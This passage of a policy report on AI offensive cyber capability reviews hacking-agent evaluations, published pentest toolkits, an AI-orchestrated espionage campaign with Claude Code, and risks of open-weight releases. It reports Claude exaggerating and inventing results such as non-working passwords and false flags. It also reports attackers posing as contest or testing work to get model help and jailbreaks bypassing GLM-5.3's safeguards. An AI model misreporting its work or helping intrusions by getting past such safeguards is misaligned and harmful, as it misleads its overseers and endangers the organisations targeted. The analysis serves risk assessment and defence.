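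The most important gap is that a good result in Zero Energy does not show whether a real security team could have caught the agent. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at attacking but hardly better at avoiding detection. It averaged 100% on network attack tasks, up from 94% for the older model, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%, but it scored 52% on avoiding detection, up from 51%. Irregular did not include GPT-6.2 Astra in this comparison, so that model may be better at avoiding detection.

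Irregular and AISI also seem to disagree about well-protected targets. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached this level. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against any that were fully hardened. These findings can both be right if "hardened" covers different levels of protection. Zero Energy followed many recommended practices, but it had a setup error and no one defending it.

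The absence of a security team would matter less if real ones often missed intruders. CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency, had its own staff attack two critical infrastructure organisations. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that they gained extensive control of both networks, and that only one organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two organisations are too few to establish a general detection rate, but they show that a test without defenders is not always unrealistic.

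The student defence competitions come closer to the test RAND wants, because attackers and defenders respond to each other. In the 2026 national final, however, experienced people directed the agents that attacked Anthropic's team. A stricter test would pit an agent working without human help against a competent security team, record when the team first noticed the agent, and repeat the match on several networks.

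The NCSC responded to Zero Energy without waiting for such a test. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says in its summary that AI progress changes the risk calculation for all organisations. That is a sensible reaction even if some doubts about the range are justified, since a company needs time to improve its defences. A week earlier, the agency had said that the AI-assisted attacks it was seeing exploited only familiar weaknesses (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). For those attacks, RAND's $20 test on vulnerable machines is probably a better guide than Zero Energy.

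## Published hacking toolkits and their use by attackers

A hacking toolkit gives less skilled people the kind of help that wins hacking contests. Its builders decide in advance how an agent should plan an attack, which programs it should run and how it should check the results, so the user mainly has to choose a target. This saves work for both authorised testers and intruders. Since 2025 several developers have published such toolkits for penetration testing. Investigators found one of them on a server used to attack company firewalls. The evidence that attackers use some of the others consists mostly of download counts and criminals' boasts.

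### From PentestGPT to Cybersecurity AI

PentestGPT (2023) used a language model to guide a person through a penetration test. Its developers had found that models handled single tasks well but lost track of the overall plan, so they gave the model a running record of the test. The model suggested the next step, and the person ran the programs, reported the results and corrected mistakes. In *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026) present PentestGPT as the first step towards their own toolkit, Cybersecurity AI (CAI). They report that PentestGPT did a little over three times as well as GPT-3.5 alone and placed 24th of 248 teams in a CTF.

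CAI, which came 20th in Palisade's first contest, runs security tools itself. Its maker, Alias Robotics, treats human oversight as optional. In the company's own test of 23 challenges, CAI solved 19 and PentestGPT solved 11. Removing the human step probably widened the range of possible users more than the higher solve rate did, because PentestGPT's users had to know how to operate the tools and recognise a bad suggestion. By January 2026, PentestGPT could also work without a person.

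The company also compared CAI with people on 54 challenges. It reports that CAI was 11 times as fast overall and cost $109 in model fees, while human labour would have cost about $17,200.

| Difficulty | CAI's total time | People's total time | People's time divided by CAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 18 min | 9 days 20 h | 799 |
| Easy | 7 h 21 min | 7 h 11 min | 0.98 |
| Medium | 8 h 17 min | 4 days 2 h | 12 |
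| Hard | 10 h 32 min | 9 h 36 min | 0.91 |
| Insane | 4 h 47 min | 3 h 6 min | 0.65 |

The human times were nearly ten days for the very easy challenges and less than ten hours for the hard ones. These are hard to believe as working times and, as in Cyber Apocalypse, probably include sleep and other interruptions. Without the very easy group, CAI's overall advantage falls from 11 times to just under four. CAI was slower than people in three of the five groups.

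Alias Robotics also reports that CAI came first at NeuroGrid in November 2025, with 41 of 45 flags, and won a $50,000 prize. CAI was apparently first only among AI-assisted teams, since the best human-only team solved every challenge.

*Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) describes CAI's entry in a 48-hour contest on industrial control systems in October 2025, which more than 1,000 teams entered. CAI led for about an hour and finished sixth, solving 32 of 34 challenges, although its developers stopped it halfway through. People fetched the challenges, submitted the flags and gave the agent small hints. CAI also took every hint the organisers offered. Its own developers ran it in the contest, so a beginner who downloads the toolkit may do much worse.

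Alias Robotics argues that well-built agents have solved jeopardy contests, so these contests no longer identify the best human talent. It wants the field to move to attack-defence contests. The 16-way tie at BSidesSF supports the company's point about talent, but a human-only team beat CAI at NeuroGrid, so in 2025 it was too early to call the format solved. The company sells this technology, so its argument also serves as advertising.

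### HexStrike AI and Villager

HexStrike AI is a published toolkit meant to strengthen defences. In late August 2025, Citrix disclosed three flaws in NetScaler, a product that manages traffic to companies' applications. The security company Check Point (2025) reports that over the next 12 hours, people on underground forums discussed using HexStrike AI to find and attack vulnerable devices. Some claimed to have succeeded. The Hacker News (2025) reports that others identified devices that seemed vulnerable and offered them for sale.

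The forum posts show that attackers noticed HexStrike AI quickly, but they are poor evidence of what it did. A seller of access has a reason to exaggerate, and a device that looks vulnerable may never have been broken into. Even a confirmed break-in would not show that HexStrike AI was responsible, because attackers can also exploit newly disclosed flaws with ordinary tools. Check Point called the episode "a pivotal moment", but the posts are weak support for that conclusion.

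Cyberspike, a group based in China, released Villager in July 2025 for red teams, specialists who simulate attacks with the target's permission. Regalado and Rousseau (2025) report in *Cyberspike Villager* that people downloaded the tool about 10,000 times in two months and that its author used to play CTFs for a Chinese team.

Regalado and Rousseau had good reasons to suspect the publisher. An earlier Cyberspike product contained AsyncRAT, a well-known program for secretly controlling other people's computers. Villager erases the records of its activity after a day. A tester normally needs those records to show the client what happened, although some red teams imitate attackers who hide their traces.

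The evidence that attackers used Villager is much weaker. Regalado and Rousseau name no victim. They treat Villager's presence on VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files, as confirmation that such tools are already in use, but security researchers upload files there too. TechRadar's *A mysterious Chinese AI pentesting tool has appeared online* adds that attackers were most likely among the people who downloaded the tool. That is a reasonable guess, but downloads can also come from researchers and automated copying. Regalado and Rousseau work for Straiker, which sells protection for AI agents and so benefits from concern about them.

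### CyberStrikeAI and the FortiGate attacks

There is better evidence for CyberStrikeAI, which a developer in China first published in November 2025. That evidence begins with a campaign against FortiGate firewalls, devices that control traffic between a company's network and the internet. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group seeking money, got into more than 600 of these firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. AWS saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the firewalls. The firewalls' owners had left the management pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second login step.

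AWS rates the attacker's own skill as low to medium. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks and write software, in a volume that would normally suggest a development team. In the break-ins AWS confirmed, the attacker stole complete databases of login details. The attacker also targeted backups, which criminals may do before demanding a ransom. But when a target had patched its software or closed the easy ways in, the attacker usually failed and moved on. AWS knows this partly because the attacker left plans and victims' data unprotected on a public server.

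The link between CyberStrikeAI and the campaign comes from *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* by Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic. AWS does not mention the toolkit. Team Cymru found it running at one of the attacker's internet addresses and recorded traffic between that address and a FortiGate device. It last saw the toolkit there on 30 January, almost three weeks before the campaign ended. The attacker therefore very probably had CyberStrikeAI, but nobody has shown which steps the toolkit carried out. The Hacker News (2026) goes beyond this evidence when it reports that the attacker used the toolkit to execute the attacks.

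Between 20 January and 26 February, Team Cymru saw 21 IP addresses running CyberStrikeAI, 16 of them in China, Singapore or Hong Kong. It linked only one of them to an attack. The others may have belonged to attackers, authorised testers or people who were just curious.

Team Cymru also thinks Chinese state hackers may well adopt the toolkit. Its developer had shared it with a project run by Knownsec, a company that reportedly works for Chinese intelligence and the military. The developer had also advertised an award from a vulnerability database that China's security ministry oversees, but later removed the mention. However, the one attacker linked to the toolkit spoke Russian and had no known state backing. Anyone can run a published toolkit, so it is hard to infer who uses it from its developer's connections.

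### The Claude Code campaign of 2025

Well-funded attackers can build their own toolkits. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that built one around Claude Code, relying mostly on ordinary open-source testing tools. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic banned the accounts it identified and notified affected organisations. Attackers have passed off intrusions as contest or testing work to get help from models.

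Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while people worked for two to ten minutes. People chose the targets, then decided when to begin an attack, whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take. Anthropic estimates that they made perhaps four to six important decisions in the campaign against each target.

The percentage is hard to interpret. Anthropic says it looked at the pace, number and pattern of requests, but has not published a calculation. If it counted actions, testing one password could count as much as choosing which government agency to attack. The total may also exclude the work people did beforehand to build the framework. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected its claim about the speed from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second.

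Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. It had similarly made up flags at PlaidCTF that April. The attackers had to spend time checking its results, but a false password is easy to detect because it fails when tried.

Security researchers quoted by The Stack complained that Anthropic published no technical traces, such as internet addresses or file fingerprints, which other organisations could have used to look for the same attackers and check Anthropic's account. This criticism is persuasive. In the FortiGate case, Amazon shared an address that allowed Team Cymru to identify CyberStrikeAI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Anthropic may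 well have had something to gain, but so did Meta, which published open models, and neither company's interests show whether the account is accurate.

Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) raises doubts about the value of the automation, given that so few attacks succeeded. The low success rate is hard to judge without knowing how many of the same targets a human team would have broken into. A group that can attack 30 organisations with little effort can also tolerate failing at most of them. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, doubted that attackers could get so much out of models that frustrated everyone else. His doubt is less convincing since RAND's 2026 study, in which Claude Code completed attack chains with no meaningful security advice, although the study cannot confirm Anthropic's 90% figure.

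The dispute was partly about what counts as autonomous. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor, calls the operation a hybrid in which people supervised the critical decisions. Anthropic describes those decisions similarly. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, considers the attacks trivial but worries that the AI largely coordinated them.

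Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 this way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. It adds that public toolkits such as PentAGI reproduce much of the 2025 group's framework. In one case, an intruder went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they do not show how common such attacks are.

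AI may have narrowed the skill gap between state-sponsored hackers and lone criminals without closing it. CyberScoop summarises the findings as showing that AI has removed the gap, but the FortiGate attacker's repeated failures suggest that skill still mattered in early 2026. Models have improved since then, though the cases also include skilled groups that used AI to work faster.

### Official warnings in late 2026

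On 3 November 2026, Richard Horne, chief executive of the NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. The concern, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), was that attackers could now find and exploit long-neglected weaknesses on a much larger scale. Software makers were by then fixing far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

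Three weeks later, on 24 November, the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving toolkits originally meant for red teams. Martin reports that the agency named Artex as the predominant toolkit, and that Artex was reportedly behind a compromise at the European Commission. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks caused downtime and others gave intruders a foothold for later use.

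The NCSC's warning is stronger evidence than the posts about HexStrike AI because it comes from organisations that had suffered incidents. However, it describes a marked rise without giving a figure, so it does not show how large the problem was. The NCSC also said that the tools these agents run offer only what a typical attacker could already get. The toolkits made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, helped by cheap open models and illegally resold access to commercial ones.

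On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December, after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less of their equipment to the internet. That advice also applies to the less sophisticated attacks, since the FortiGate attacker relied on management pages that anyone online could reach.

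### Whether to publish offensive tools

Alias Robotics says it wants defenders to be able to respond at least as fast as attackers. A small company that can't afford regular penetration tests might use a free toolkit to find an exposed device or a weak password before a criminal does. But finding a weakness helps only if somebody fixes it. Alias Robotics used CAI to find serious flaws in a manufacturer's heat pumps and reported them in June 2025, but they were still there more than 120 days later.

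Supporters of publication can also argue that publishing a toolkit adds little risk, because the tools it uses are already public and capable attackers can combine them without help. The NCSC's comment about familiar tools and the group that built its own framework around Claude Code both support this argument. But a toolkit can increase harm without adding a new technique. If it lets an intruder try thousands of firewalls instead of dozens, the intruder becomes more dangerous, even if every break-in still depends on a weak password.

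Alias Robotics disputes that AI favours attackers. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite an experiment by members of the company that found no statistical advantage for attack when defenders also used AI. As with RAND's trial, this result does not prove that attackers had no advantage. Many real defenders also do not use such tools. Operators of critical infrastructure have been slow to adopt the systems from DARPA's contest, while criminals can try a new toolkit without anyone's approval.

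Publication also shows investigators what to look for. Team Cymru could count CyberStrikeAI servers because they revealed the toolkit's name to anyone who connected, although a careful attacker could presumably change this behaviour. Selling a tool instead of publishing it offers only limited protection. Regalado and Rousseau point to Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for authorised testers that criminals also adopted.

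Withholding everything that might help an attacker would mean restricting research as well as software. AWS found that the FortiGate attacker's AI-generated plans referred to academic work on offensive agents. Defenders also rely on this work to understand the threats they face. In an assessment looking ahead to 2027, the NCSC judged that capable open-source models would probably make it easier to build tools for both defence and attack.

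The case for withholding a general-purpose toolkit was stronger in 2025, when many beginners could not direct a model well enough to solve a contest challenge. By early 2026, an ordinary coding agent could complete RAND's attack chains with almost no guidance, so a specialised toolkit now helps an unskilled person less. The choice between commercial and open-weight models still matters, because developers cannot stop misuse of open-weight models. Veria Labs' published agent used commercial models.

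Keeping a new toolkit private would probably achieve little, because several are already public. Developers could still leave out features that erase evidence, and wait to add attacks on newly disclosed flaws until owners have had time to install patches. These limits would make authorised testing somewhat slower and less realistic. A skilled attacker could restore the missing parts, but less skilled attackers, who depend most on ready-made tools, would be the least able to do so.

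## Releasing open-weight models that can hack

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss model, after training private copies on hacking challenges to see how dangerous somebody else could make it. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a far more capable model, and said it had first removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. Neither company could withdraw its model after publication, so each had to judge the risk beforehand.

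### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If a free program already finds a certain kind of flaw, a model that finds the same flaws at the same cost adds very little risk, even if a demonstration looks alarming.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a way to estimate it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). For each kind of misuse, their framework has an assessor work through six steps:

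1. Identify the threat and who would carry it out.
2. Establish how much of the harm already occurs without open models.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" examined several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, and concluded that existing research was not good enough to establish the marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add beyond existing technologies. The paper did not show that this risk was low.

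In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency that advises the president, took a similar view in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It advised the government not to restrict open weights at that time, but to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

The risk that a release adds depends on what it is compared with. A model may let an attacker do much more than a search engine would, but no more than a rival open model released a month earlier. Attackers can also misuse commercial models, as the person who broke into the FortiGate firewalls did. A developer that wants to release a model can choose the comparison that makes the added risk look smallest.

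### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of open models had usually tested how often the finished model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that an attacker can change a released model, so these tests are a poor guide to what it could be made to do. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, therefore tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. For cybersecurity, they trained it further on CTF challenges. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI did not release the modified versions.

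The researchers tested the model on professional-level CTF challenges kept out of its training and on five small cyber ranges. They compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High", its label for capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. The extra training raised the professional CTF score by less than the margin of error and left it below o3's. No model, including o3, completed a range without hints.

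OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High level in either field. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

The choice of comparison models weakens the cybersecurity half of the study. To test marginal risk, the researchers needed to compare gpt-oss with other open-weight models. They did this in biology, using three open-weight rivals as well as o3, but in cybersecurity they used only o3. The cybersecurity tests therefore show that gpt-oss was a weaker hacker than a closed model, but not how much it added to what an attacker could already download.

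CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later published scores that partly fill the gap. The scores cover Cybench as well as CVE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can exploit real flaws in web applications.

| Model | Weights | Cybench | CVE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 73.5% | 65.6% |
| gpt-oss | Open | 49.5% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Open | 35.5% | 36.0% |
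| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 40.0% | 50.5% |

DeepSeek R1-0528 was already available when OpenAI made its decision, and gpt-oss did better on both sets, so OpenAI's release probably raised the hacking ability of open models, though not by much. Kimi K2 Thinking came out a few months later and overtook gpt-oss on CVE-Bench. CAISI also found that, a month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads as gpt-oss had at the same point, so the two releases may have differed more in how widely they spread than in how well they could hack.

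A second objection is that the estimate becomes outdated, because the weights of gpt-oss are fixed but people keep improving the scaffolds that run such models. Palisade's work on the high-school-level set showed how large the effect of better scaffolds can be. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple and that ones which divide the work among several agents might do better. Many of the failures they saw involved bad use of time, trouble with tools and giving up too early on a promising approach, all of which a better scaffold could plausibly reduce.

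However, the researchers tried several other ways to improve the model's performance, and none added more than four percentage points. They also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each challenge to reach a 75% success rate on the professional set. Someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws might accept that many failures, but the researchers argue that so many would probably deter an attacker who wants to stay hidden on a live network.

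Later improvements have probably not made gpt-oss a serious danger, because attackers can now download much better models. They are a bigger problem for worst-case testing as a method. A developer can repeat the test when scaffolds improve, but it can't recall the released weights if the new result is bad. It would therefore be wise to release only models that test well below the level the developer considers unacceptable. gpt-oss met that standard, since it failed every cyber range.

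### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot put K3.1 Pro into its own apps on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. The model is an upgrade of Kimi K3, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters. The company said it had removed the cyberattack material so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports the decision alongside wider fears that more autonomous AI could greatly increase hacking.

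Moonshot measured the effect on an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 19.0% |

Without filtering, the upgrade would have raised the score from 33.3 to 90.5, a gain of 57.2 points. The published model scored 81.0, so filtering removed 9.5 points, or roughly a sixth of that gain.

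The filtered model failed twice as many tasks as the unfiltered one, a difference that percentage points understate because both scores are near the top of the scale. The odds of success, meaning the chance of solving a task divided by the chance of failing it, were about 0.5 for K3, 9.5 for the unfiltered version and 4.3 for the filtered version that was released. On a logarithmic scale of odds, the kind CAISI uses to combine cyber tests, filtering removed about 27% of the gain over K3, so most of the new ability survived both by this measure and in percentage points.

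The cuts dropped K3.1 Pro below a rival open model on the same test. Moonshot reported a score of 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which the unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have beaten but the released version did not reach. If only this test mattered, an attacker choosing among open models would have gained nothing from Moonshot's release, and the marginal-risk approach would count that as a success.

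Independent tests are less reassuring. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) found that the two models did about equally well on three new cyber ranges, which had stronger security measures than AISI's earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest range. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to selected users in June, and no open-weight model had previously reached its level. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42 and that K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, so AISI did not need to modify it.

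AISI's results show that a filtered model can still carry out a whole attack on a simulated company. The unfiltered version might have gone further, but the results don't cover it.

### What filtering can achieve

Filtering leaves less for an attacker to recover than refusal training, which teaches the model not to use dangerous knowledge it still has. Wallace and colleagues brought a model's refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while largely preserving its other abilities.

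The best evidence on filtering training data comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained models on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological threats. The models withstood a considerable amount of later training on that material, but they could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it, and an agent with web access can find such information itself.

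Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology, because so much of it is ordinary programming. A model that understands how a program handles memory can repair a flaw or exploit it. K3.1 Pro also became much better at coding, and some of its progress at hacking very likely came with that improvement. It scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Moonshot could have removed more hacking material only by also removing material that programmers need, including those who fix security flaws.

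How much a developer removes also matters. OpenAI roughly halved several collections of biological material for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on the model's biology scores.

Someone with the weights can train the missing skill back in. Retraining a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters is too expensive for most criminals, but if one group does it and publishes the result, everyone else can download it. Many attacks may not require retraining, since AISI used the model unmodified.

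Outsiders may also be unable to check what a developer left out of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases, and none included the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. If K3.1 Pro also lacks one, researchers can test the model's skills but have to take Moonshot's word about the filtering.

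Filtering is still worth doing where it has few drawbacks. It seems to have made K3.1 Pro a slightly weaker hacking tool, and may have delayed when a stronger one became freely available. But filtering alone cannot make it safe to release a highly capable coding model.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by how long ago a closed model first reached the open model's score.

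In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on security tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The best open model was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matched it with Claude Opus 4.6, the same closed model that AISI had chosen for single tasks. In October the research group Epoch AI used a combined index of cyber tests, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports the result for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

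| Open-weight model | Kind of test | Closed model at a similar level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Single security tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Cyber ranges | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Combined index | The best of 6–7 months earlier | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Three new cyber ranges | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4–5 months |

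The last figure comes from the two release dates. AISI itself says only that the gap has "broadly held" since July.

Four to seven months is therefore a fair summary, but the figure has weaknesses. AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence than its single-task results because it has fewer ranges. It also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, and probably underestimated them slightly. An attacker who has a copy of an open model can spend months adapting it.

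The gap also grows every day until the next open release. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index of general ability, on which K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the publicly available closed models when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December. This gap is smaller than the one on security tasks. Moonshot's filtering could be part of the reason, but closed developers may have made faster progress at hacking than at other things.

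A gap measured in months can correspond to a large difference in ability. In July, CAISI (2026) and AISI jointly tested the earlier Kimi K3. On the 32-step range The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the range in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. In a separate test with 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, but the leading models did about 20 times.

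K3 was the first open model to complete The Last Ones, only about three months after Claude Mythos Preview did so in April. K3 was much further from completing it reliably.

Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a fixed-length range run cost about $85 with either of the two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

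### What has changed since 2024

The advice to monitor open weights was based on a lack of evidence, but much more evidence is now available. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in one controlled test, GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each, from fixes that had not yet reached users. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) covers a test by the security company Irregular in which the same model completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, Irregular's best result for an open model.

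There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. In its November warning, the NCSC mentioned cheap open models but did not measure their contribution, so the fourth step of the 2024 framework is at best partly answered.

Each open release adds to what attackers already have, which makes the next one look less important by comparison. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of The Last Ones on average in June, K3 reached step 17 in July, and by December K3.1 Pro matched a restricted Anthropic model on better-protected networks. A developer that compared each of these models only with the best previous open model might approve every release, even though together they greatly increased what attackers could do.

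Wallace and colleagues had foreseen this problem. They advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, because a series of small steps could make open models dangerous without any single release standing out. This is a sound correction to the 2024 approach. A developer could decide in advance not to publish models above a set level of ability, whatever its rivals have done. But a developer that holds back alone loses users and influence, while attackers use a rival's model instead.

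On Raschka's index, the best American open model in early December, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed leaders, while China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If the United States had banned open releases that autumn, attackers would still have had the better Chinese model. A ban would have mattered less to them than to American companies, universities and anyone who prefers not to depend on Chinese models.

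### The case for publishing

AISI, which measures how dangerous these models are, also lists good reasons to have them. An organisation can run an open model without sending data to the developer, adapt it to a particular task, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Privacy matters a great deal in security work, because a hospital or power company may be unwilling to send details of its network to an outside firm. It can use an open model to look for weaknesses without sharing those details.

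Z.ai made a similar argument for GLM-5.3, saying the model's skills could help defenders find and repair weaknesses earlier. Anthropic criticised the release but accepts that defenders can benefit. It is unclear how much they have benefited so far. There are many tests of how well models attack, but nobody has published a comparable count of flaws that defenders found and fixed with open models.

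Publishing a model's weights also lets outsiders examine it. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires the weights. Once they are public, any qualified group can test the model for as long as it likes without asking the developer for access. Much of what people know about GLM-5.3's hacking abilities comes from organisations with no stake in Z.ai.

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argues that a few companies are trying to control access to AI, as one company once tried to control access to the web. He points to a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language, and to East African farmers who diagnose cassava diseases on a phone with no signal. He says the broadcaster and the farmers needed nobody's permission and could not have rented such tools.

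These examples are persuasive about the value of open models in general, but they are less relevant to the most capable ones. A model that recognises diseased leaves on a phone doesn't need to be able to break into a company network, and a rule that covered only the strongest hacking models wouldn't affect it. But Krikorian's broader worry does apply to the most capable models, because a cap on what anyone may publish would leave the strongest models with a handful of companies and the governments those companies choose to work with.

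### The case against

AISI says that openly releasing a highly cyber-capable model creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", because the developer permanently gives up most of its safeguards.

In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) present Anthropic's case against Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got around the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. They conclude that the release significantly increased what malicious people could do.

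Anthropic sells a competing product and gains if customers distrust free ones, but the tests by government institutes support the same conclusion. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint evaluation, and K3.1 Pro refused nothing.

Safeguards on closed models also fail, as the 2025 espionage campaign with Claude Code showed. But Anthropic could interrupt that campaign, whereas Z.ai and Moonshot could not stop someone running a private copy of their models. Closed access is still valuable because it makes misuse riskier for the attacker and easier to interrupt.

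Others object to open weights for different reasons. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that sells no models, treats capable Chinese open-weight models as a growing threat to American national security. Dean W. Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, warned that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism", according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. His warning offers little evidence of how dangerous such models are, and it seems inconsistent with OpenAI's own release of gpt-oss.

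As a compromise, Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners two weeks before publishing the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The delay gave some defenders a head start, but two weeks is short when manufacturers can leave reported flaws unfixed for months. Open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, which gives defenders a longer warning, provided that somebody has tested the closed models and they act on the results.

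The benefits of publishing a model well behind the best closed models, like gpt-oss, probably outweighed the added risk. The case for publishing is much weaker when a model can match one that a competitor chose to restrict, particularly if the model's own developer has checked only whether other open models are equally dangerous. Giving defenders access for longer before publication would keep most of the benefits, though the developer would lose some of its lead.

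### Rules in the United States, the European Union and China

The US government has so far left the decision to release weights largely to developers. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models, and Krikorian writes that in the summer of 2026 Washington "debated a ban and declined it". The monitoring that officials recommended in 2024 is taking place, for example in CAISI's reports on Chinese models. CAISI published its assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before the deadline Moonshot had set itself for releasing the weights. The findings could warn defenders, but CAISI had no power over Moonshot, which is based in Beijing.

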